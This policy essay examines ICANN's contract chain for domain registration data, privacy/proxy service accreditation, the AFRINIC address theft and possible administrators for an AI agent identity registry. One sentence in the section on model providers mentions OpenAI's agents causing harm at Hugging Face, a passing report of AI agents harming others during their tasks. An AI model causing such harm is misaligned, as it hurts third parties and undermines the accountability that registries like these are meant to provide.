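A chain of contracts binds people who register domains to ICANN's WHOIS rules, and each party in the chain can punish only the next one. ICANN can't fine someone who registers under a false name, because it isn't a government and has no contract with that person.

### The chain of contracts

Suppose the bakery gets its .com name from the web designer who built its site. The designer resells domains for a registrar, which enters the name in the master list for .com. A company called Verisign keeps that list. Both Verisign and the registrar have contracts with ICANN.

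| Contract | Main duties | After a breach |
|---|---|---|
| ICANN and the registry | Keep the master list, answer lookups, and take names only from registrars that ICANN has accredited | A formal notice and, in the end, loss of the right to run the domain ending |
| ICANN and the registrar | Collect and check registrants' details, and answer requests for hidden data | A formal notice, then suspension or loss of accreditation |
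| The registrar and its reseller | Follow the same rules when selling to customers | The registrar can end the arrangement |
| The registrar and the registrant | Give correct details and keep them up to date | The registrar can suspend or cancel the domain |

OpenSRS, Tucows's service for resellers, says in its *ICANN86 Policy Recap* that a registrar must meet ICANN's requirements even when a reseller, such as a web designer, deals with the customer. ICANN therefore doesn't have to find the reseller to enforce those requirements.

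Ending a registrar's accreditation is drastic, because all its customers would have to move to another company. Most enforcement is much milder. From September to December 2025, ICANN received 55 complaints about requests for hidden data. It rejected 26 as invalid or outside its powers and resolved 5 with the registrars, according to ICANN's *Enforcement of Non-Public Registration Data Disclosure Request Obligations* (2025). It rejected eight of the 26 because a proxy service's own details were already in the public record.

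The small hotel with the false bookings isn't a party to any of these contracts. It can complain to ICANN, but it can't enforce a registrar's promises to ICANN. Verio failed when it tried to rely on such promises to defend its use of WHOIS data for marketing.

#### Where the records are kept

Some registries hold a copy of every registrant's details. Others, including the .com registry for most of its history, hold little more than the registrar's name, the name servers and the registration dates. That is why Verio's software had to query each registrar for the registrant's telephone number.

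ICANN planned to make all generic registries keep full copies of registration data, but dropped the plan after the European privacy law took effect. According to GAC, a registrar now has to pass the data to the registry only if both agree that they have a legal basis for the transfer and they have signed a data protection agreement.

An agent registry would face the same choice about whether to keep a central copy of registrants' details. A central copy would let it detect that someone had used one company number to register agents through five different registrars, but a thief who broke in would get everybody's details at once.

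### Who pays for accurate records?

Registrars pay for checks on registration data, but most of the benefit goes to other people, such as a hotel owner, a trademark lawyer or a police officer, who can all look up a domain for free. A registrar that asks for identity documents has higher costs and loses customers to competitors that don't.

Tucows wants the people who request hidden data to pay for the system that handles their requests. The money now comes from fees that registrars and registries pay ICANN, and so ultimately from registrants, as OpenSRS's *ICANN84 recap* points out. ICANN once estimated that a full disclosure system could cost up to $107 million a year, according to Domain Brief's *Warum es kein einheitliches System für Domaindaten gibt*. A cheaper design, published for comment in November 2026, would allow charging requesters but not the people whose data they want. Domain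 Brief's *Der neue SSAD-Entwurf streicht die Akkreditierung aller Nutzer* reports that the design would also drop the plan to vet every requester, which the drafting team considered too expensive.

Privacy and proxy services make registrars' incentives worse. A registrar can sell a customer a domain and then sell, or give away, a service that hides the customer's identity. A proxy service also saves the registrar from having to weigh requests for that customer's details.

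#### The registrars' reply

Registrars answer that they also carry the legal risk if they disclose someone's details improperly. EuroDNS, a registrar in Luxembourg, weighs every request under EU privacy law. It discloses data automatically only to authorities in Luxembourg or elsewhere in the EU, according to EuroDNS's *ICANN 86 Seville*. Proof that a request comes from a foreign police force makes disclosure more likely but doesn't guarantee it.

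Registrars also have to work out who is making each request, because nobody else does. Domain Brief reports that towards the end of Tucows's time in RDRS, a fifth of the requests it received through the portal were misdirected. Many of these came from registrants who needed help with their own accounts.

This is a good reason for registrars to be careful with private individuals' details. It is a weaker reason to hide companies' details, and it doesn't justify selling domains to customers whose details nobody has checked.

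An agent registry could avoid some of these problems if operators paid for their own identity checks, websites could look up an agent's status for free, and people who asked to see a hidden name paid a small fee, refunded if the request was reasonable. The registry would also need legal protection for good-faith disclosures. Otherwise its staff would have the same reason to refuse requests as a registrar's staff.

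### Accrediting privacy services

For more than a decade, ICANN has been trying to regulate the companies that stand in for registrants.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2010 | Law enforcement agencies ask ICANN to vet proxy services and to let registrars accept only the ones it has accredited; GAC endorses this |
| October 2013 | The GNSO Council, which manages policy for generic domains, starts work on a policy |
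| January 2016 | The Council approves the policy unanimously |
| August 2016 | ICANN's board adopts it |
| 2019 | ICANN suspends the work because of the new European privacy law |
| June 2024 | A team of volunteers starts again |
| December 2026 | Target date for public comment on draft rules |

Every member of the original working group supported the final recommendations, according to the GNSO Council's *Adoption of the Final Recommendations from the Policy Development Process Working Group* (2016), so the long delay didn't start with a split vote. The members agreed that accreditation should exist but left open what it would involve.

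Until the new rules take effect, interim rules in the 2013 registrar contract apply to services that registrars offer through affiliates and resellers, according to ICANN's *Privacy and Proxy Services Accreditation* (2024). Under the same contract, any registrant who lets someone else use a domain is liable for harm from its wrongful use, unless the registrant names the user within seven days of receiving reasonable evidence of harm. This gives proxy services a reason to name their customers, but a victim may have to go to court to enforce the liability.

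#### What is a proxy service?

A strict reading of the 2015 definition of a proxy service includes a lawyer who registers a domain in her own name for a client. The volunteers on ICANN's implementation review team met 19 times in 13 months, partly to decide whether they could change that definition themselves or had to ask the GNSO Council. ICANN's *Privacy and Proxy Services Accreditation Issues Implementation Review Team Threshold Question Responses* (2025) adds that a registrar may be unable to know that a customer is acting for someone else.

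The team has discussed four ways to organise the rules, as GAC describes them:

- Every privacy or proxy service signs its own contract with ICANN.
- Registrars that want to offer such services can opt in through a fast track.
- ICANN puts the requirements into the registrar contract, and registrars that don't offer such services opt out.
- Nobody is accredited, and registrars put the requirements into their contracts with registrants.

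The last option would avoid a new bureaucracy. A registrar would make anyone who registers a domain for someone else agree to certain terms. But ICANN would have to rely on the registrar to notice when a customer broke the terms.

#### Each side's reasons

Registrars object most strongly to a wide scope. EuroDNS says that law firms, web agencies and people who once registered a domain for a relative would never have sought accreditation. It also complains that some members of the team want every registrant to reveal who runs the website behind a domain. EuroDNS regards that as a rule for publishers, not for domain names.

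Tucows also objects to the cost of accrediting resellers, which would mean new fees for ICANN and perhaps changes to its bylaws. Some team members worry about web designers who list themselves as the owner of a customer's domain and keep no independent copy of the customer's details. If the designer disappeared, the customer might be unable to prove that it owned the domain. OpenSRS agrees that this could happen but thinks the designer and the customer should sort it out between them.

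Some volunteers have asked whether the policy still matters now that most registration data is hidden. It should, because a registrar can avoid requests for the hidden details by listing a proxy service instead of the registrant.

The ICANN Business Constituency's *Comment on Registration Data Request Service (RDRS) Policy Alignment Analysis* (2025) also argues for disclosing the customer's details in response to legitimate requests. It suggests limiting the rules to "known proxy services", including those run by registrars' affiliates, and labelling each registrant as a person, a company, a known proxy service or unknown. EuroDNS also considers a programme for registrars' own services achievable. Both sides could therefore probably accept a narrow rule, and they disagree mostly about other proxy services.

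A narrow rule would have addressed much of the problem years ago. But registrars lose nothing while the talks continue, and no deadline forces the other parties to settle for less than they want.

#### Law against contract

ICANN has been slow elsewhere too. In March 2022 its board adopted recommendations on how to mark whether a registrant is a company or a person. By August 2026, work to implement them hadn't started and was waiting for other projects to free up staff, according to Domain Brief's *Bei der Unterscheidung juristischer Personen bleibt vorerst alles beim Alten*.

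The German registry DENIC has published companies' data since December 2025 because the EU's NIS2 directive, adopted in 2022, requires it. The change took three years, which is slow, but ICANN's contracts still let each registrar decide whether to publish such data.

An agent registry would need its own definition of a proxy before it opened. Roomfinder, the vendor of the booking assistant, might register agents for thousands of customers, while an accountant might set up and register just one for the bakery. To avoid having to decide whether the accountant is a "service", the registry could simply hold whoever signs the registration responsible for the agent until they name a customer whose identity the registry has checked.

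### When the registry itself is corrupted

In a chain of contracts, everyone relies on the body that keeps the master list, and that body can fail. In 2021 AFRINIC, the regional registry that hands out IP addresses in Africa, reported that someone had taken about 2.4 million addresses from its pool without authority and assigned them to organisations that had no right to them. About 1.8 million more, which other organisations had held since before AFRINIC existed, appeared to be compromised, and a member of AFRINIC's own staff was suspected.

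This was worse than a registrant entering a false name. Anyone who looked up one of those addresses got a wrong answer from the official source. The addresses were also worth tens of millions of dollars, because almost no new ones were left.

Entries in an agent registry might instead be valuable because large platforms trust registered agents. A criminal might then bribe a clerk to mark a fake company as verified or to move the bakery's good record to another agent. The registry could require two people to approve such changes and record them in a log that outsiders can check for alterations. A log like DNSid's would show when an entry changed, though not whether the clerk had a good reason.

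AFRINIC also shows why a registry needs money and legal protection: an agent registry won't remove a rich operator if it can't survive that operator's lawsuit. In a separate dispute in 2021, AFRINIC tried to withdraw addresses from a large member. The member sued, and a court in Mauritius, where AFRINIC is based, froze the registry's bank accounts.

### Four possible administrators

| Administrator | Leverage over operators | Independence | Reach across borders | Risk of capture |
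|---|---|---|---|---|
| National regulator with private certifiers | Fines and removal from the register | Independent of the industry, but perhaps not of the government | Its own country, and foreign firms that want customers there | Certifiers live on fees from the companies they assess |
| Domain name industry | Suspension of an agent's domain | Earns money from every name | Nearly worldwide | Companies that sell names help write the rules |
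| Competing registrars under a new authority | Withdrawal of credentials, if websites ask for them | Depends on an authority that nobody has set up | Potentially worldwide | Registrars may compete by checking less |
| Model providers and large platforms | Closing an account or blocking an agent | They would judge their own customers and rivals | Worldwide for hosted models | The administrator is itself a party to many disputes |

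#### A national regulator

A regulator can bind people who never signed a contract with it. It could order Roomfinder to keep logs and fine it if it didn't. That power is the main attraction of a law such as S. 5051, the US bill that would give the job to the FTC and outside certifiers.

A registry run by a national government would have limited reach abroad. An American regulator could remove a foreign provider from its list but might not be able to find out who the provider's customers were. EuroDNS's practice suggests that a company in Luxembourg would weigh a request for that information under European law and might refuse. Estonia could link an agent to one of its residents with great certainty but still know nothing about an agent from Brazil.

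Governments could also misuse a register of who runs which agents. Separating the people who hold the names from those who investigate operators would reduce this risk.

#### The domain name industry

Domain companies already run a worldwide lookup system. With a scheme like DNSid, an operator could use a domain it already owns, and websites could check it without new infrastructure. No other candidate could start as quickly in as many countries.

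These companies would also profit. Identity Digital, which is behind DNSid, promotes it as "Birth Certificates for AI Agents", and GoDaddy is among the other domain companies backing similar ideas, as Domain Name Wire reports. Identity Digital's advisers include Vint Cerf, who helped design the internet's basic protocols and establish ICANN, and David Conrad, ICANN's former chief technology officer. Their expertise is a good reason to take the technical design seriously, but the company still has an interest in a system where every agent needs a domain and registration is easy.

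ICANN would be an awkward choice to enforce the rules. Its bylaws forbid it from regulating services that use domain names, so it could set terms for an agent's domain but not for what the agent does on a hotel's website.

Domain registrants also have little protection against mistaken suspensions. ICANN's contracts don't require registrars to offer an appeal when they suspend a domain for abuse, according to Domain Brief. The association of European country registries would like a right to object when no public authority took part in the decision. If a registrar suspended the bakery's agent by mistake, the bakery would need a quick answer to avoid running out of flour.

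#### Competing private registrars

*Agent Identity Registry System* (Drake, 2026) proposes copying the domain industry's structure without using domains as the main identifiers. A new authority would set policy, registry operators would keep the master lists, and competing registrars would enrol agents. Like DNSid, it is an internet draft.

Drake would tie an agent's identity to a physical security chip where one is available:

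1. The agent's software proves to a registrar that it can use a secret key inside the chip. The chip's manufacturer has certified the key, and nobody should be able to copy it out.
2. The registrar turns the chip's public key into a short fingerprint.
3. The registry operator checks that no other registrar has enrolled a chip with the same fingerprint.
4. The agent gets a permanent identifier, which websites can check through widely used login standards.

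In this scheme, someone who wanted 1,000 trusted identities would need 1,000 devices. That would stop a spammer from creating them for free, though software without a chip could still enrol at a lower level of trust. Registrars would have to pass yearly audits and hold a bond or insurance to cover the cost of closing down. Daily backups would let another company take over if a registry operator failed.

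Drake's draft describes what a governance authority should do but "does not define or empower" one. Without such an authority, nobody can accredit registrars or expel a dishonest one. Drake also has a commercial interest, since his company, 1id.com, already acts as a registrar.

A more basic problem for the hotel is that a registry entry may not lead to anyone, because Drake designed the system for agents that may have no human operator. If the registry holds an operator's email address, the public lookup leaves it out. The hotel would learn that it had encountered the same device before, which would help it block the agent, but it would have to ask someone else who the operator was.

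Competition between registrars could weaken the checks too. Phishers favour domain registrars with low prices and automatic sign-up, and dishonest operators would look for the same in agent registrars. High entry requirements for registrars help prevent this, but they also keep out honest firms. OpenSRS notes that the cost of ICANN accreditation is already a barrier to registrars in poorer regions.

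#### Model providers and large platforms

A model provider has its customer's account, payment details and perhaps logs. It can stop every agent on that account within minutes, whatever country the customer is in. A large platform can block an agent just as fast, and neither has to wait for a new institution to be set up.

Providers and platforms both have reasons to use this power badly. A provider earns money from the customer it would have to suspend. A platform with its own shopping agent might use security as a pretext to act against competing agents, which S. 5051 tries to prevent. When a provider's own agents cause the harm, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face, the company under investigation also holds the best records.

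If providers became strict about identity, some of the worst operators would presumably switch to downloaded models.

#### Dividing the work

Several bodies could share the work of running an agent registry, as they do in the system behind GLEIF's company codes. Public authorities oversee GLEIF, GLEIF accredits issuers, and the issuers check companies against official registers. An agent registry could use this arrangement for operators' identities and leave the agents' keys to a technical scheme such as DNSid. Model providers would keep the logs, and a regulator could inspect them. This division would make it hard for any single company to corrupt the whole system, but the hotel would need one place to complain. Otherwise, each body would send it to the next.

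### Do others have to refuse the unregistered?

A common argument is that a registry can work only if others must refuse anyone who isn't in it. Such refusal gets people to register, but it doesn't make them give accurate information. Domains meet this condition automatically, since an unregistered name doesn't work, and many WHOIS records were still wrong.

#### Telephone companies

The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) has tried this with automated telephone calls. Phone companies must file a description in its Robocall Mitigation Database of how they prevent illegal calls. Since September 2021, phone companies have had to refuse calls that come directly from a US phone company that isn't listed. A company removed from the database can't connect its customers' calls, which can put it out of business.

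The FCC at first accepted filings with little checking. In 2023 it threatened to remove 20 companies over bad filings, including one that had uploaded a Windows printer test page instead of a plan. In August 2025 it removed more than 1,200 companies.

Four years of compulsory listing clearly didn't end the problem, but the effect on calls is hard to measure. YouMail, which makes call-blocking software, estimated that Americans received about 50 billion automated calls in 2021 and about 53 billion in 2024. These totals include lawful calls, such as reminders from a doctor, and the largest removals from the database came after 2024. Nobody knows how many calls there would have been without the database.

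#### European and Chinese registers

The EU's AI Act requires providers of many "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to enter them in an EU database before selling them. Public authorities must not use a system they find is unregistered, but private companies have no equivalent duty. The requirement has no track record yet. It was originally due to apply from August 2026, but the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone the high-risk rules by up to 16 months.

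Since March 2022, China has required companies whose recommendation algorithms can influence public opinion to file information about the algorithms with the internet regulator within ten working days of launching the service. The regulator publishes part of each filing. Under separate rules from January 2023, app stores must check whether apps that generate synthetic media have made the required filings, and can refuse or remove those that haven't. This helps enforcement because a few app stores are much easier to supervise than thousands of developers.

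Both registers list systems or algorithms and the companies that provide them. The bakery's purchasing agent would share a single entry with many other customers' agents, so the hotel could not use either register to find out who had made a booking.

#### Company codes

GLEIF's codes are a better example of enforcement by refusal. Since 2018, EU rules have barred investment firms from carrying out certain trades for companies without a code, and the number of codes rose sharply as the start date approached. Firms could apply the rule easily because they already had to know who their clients were. Issuers had also checked each company's details before granting a code, whereas the FCC hadn't checked phone companies' plans.

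#### Recognising an unregistered agent

Refusing service to the unregistered requires someone who can identify them. ICANN has run into this problem with proxy services. During work on the accreditation rules, ICANN suggested that registrars should not "knowingly" accept domains from proxy services that break the rules. That wording protects a registrar that couldn't have known, but it also lets through any proxy service that looks like an ordinary customer.

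Agents that look like ordinary customers would also escape enforcement. But a platform with a separate interface for agents can require a registration number from everything that connects to it, and a bank can require one before it lets an agent make payments. In both cases, the agent can't get what it needs without identifying itself.

The small hotel has no such hold over an agent that fills in its booking form as a human guest would.
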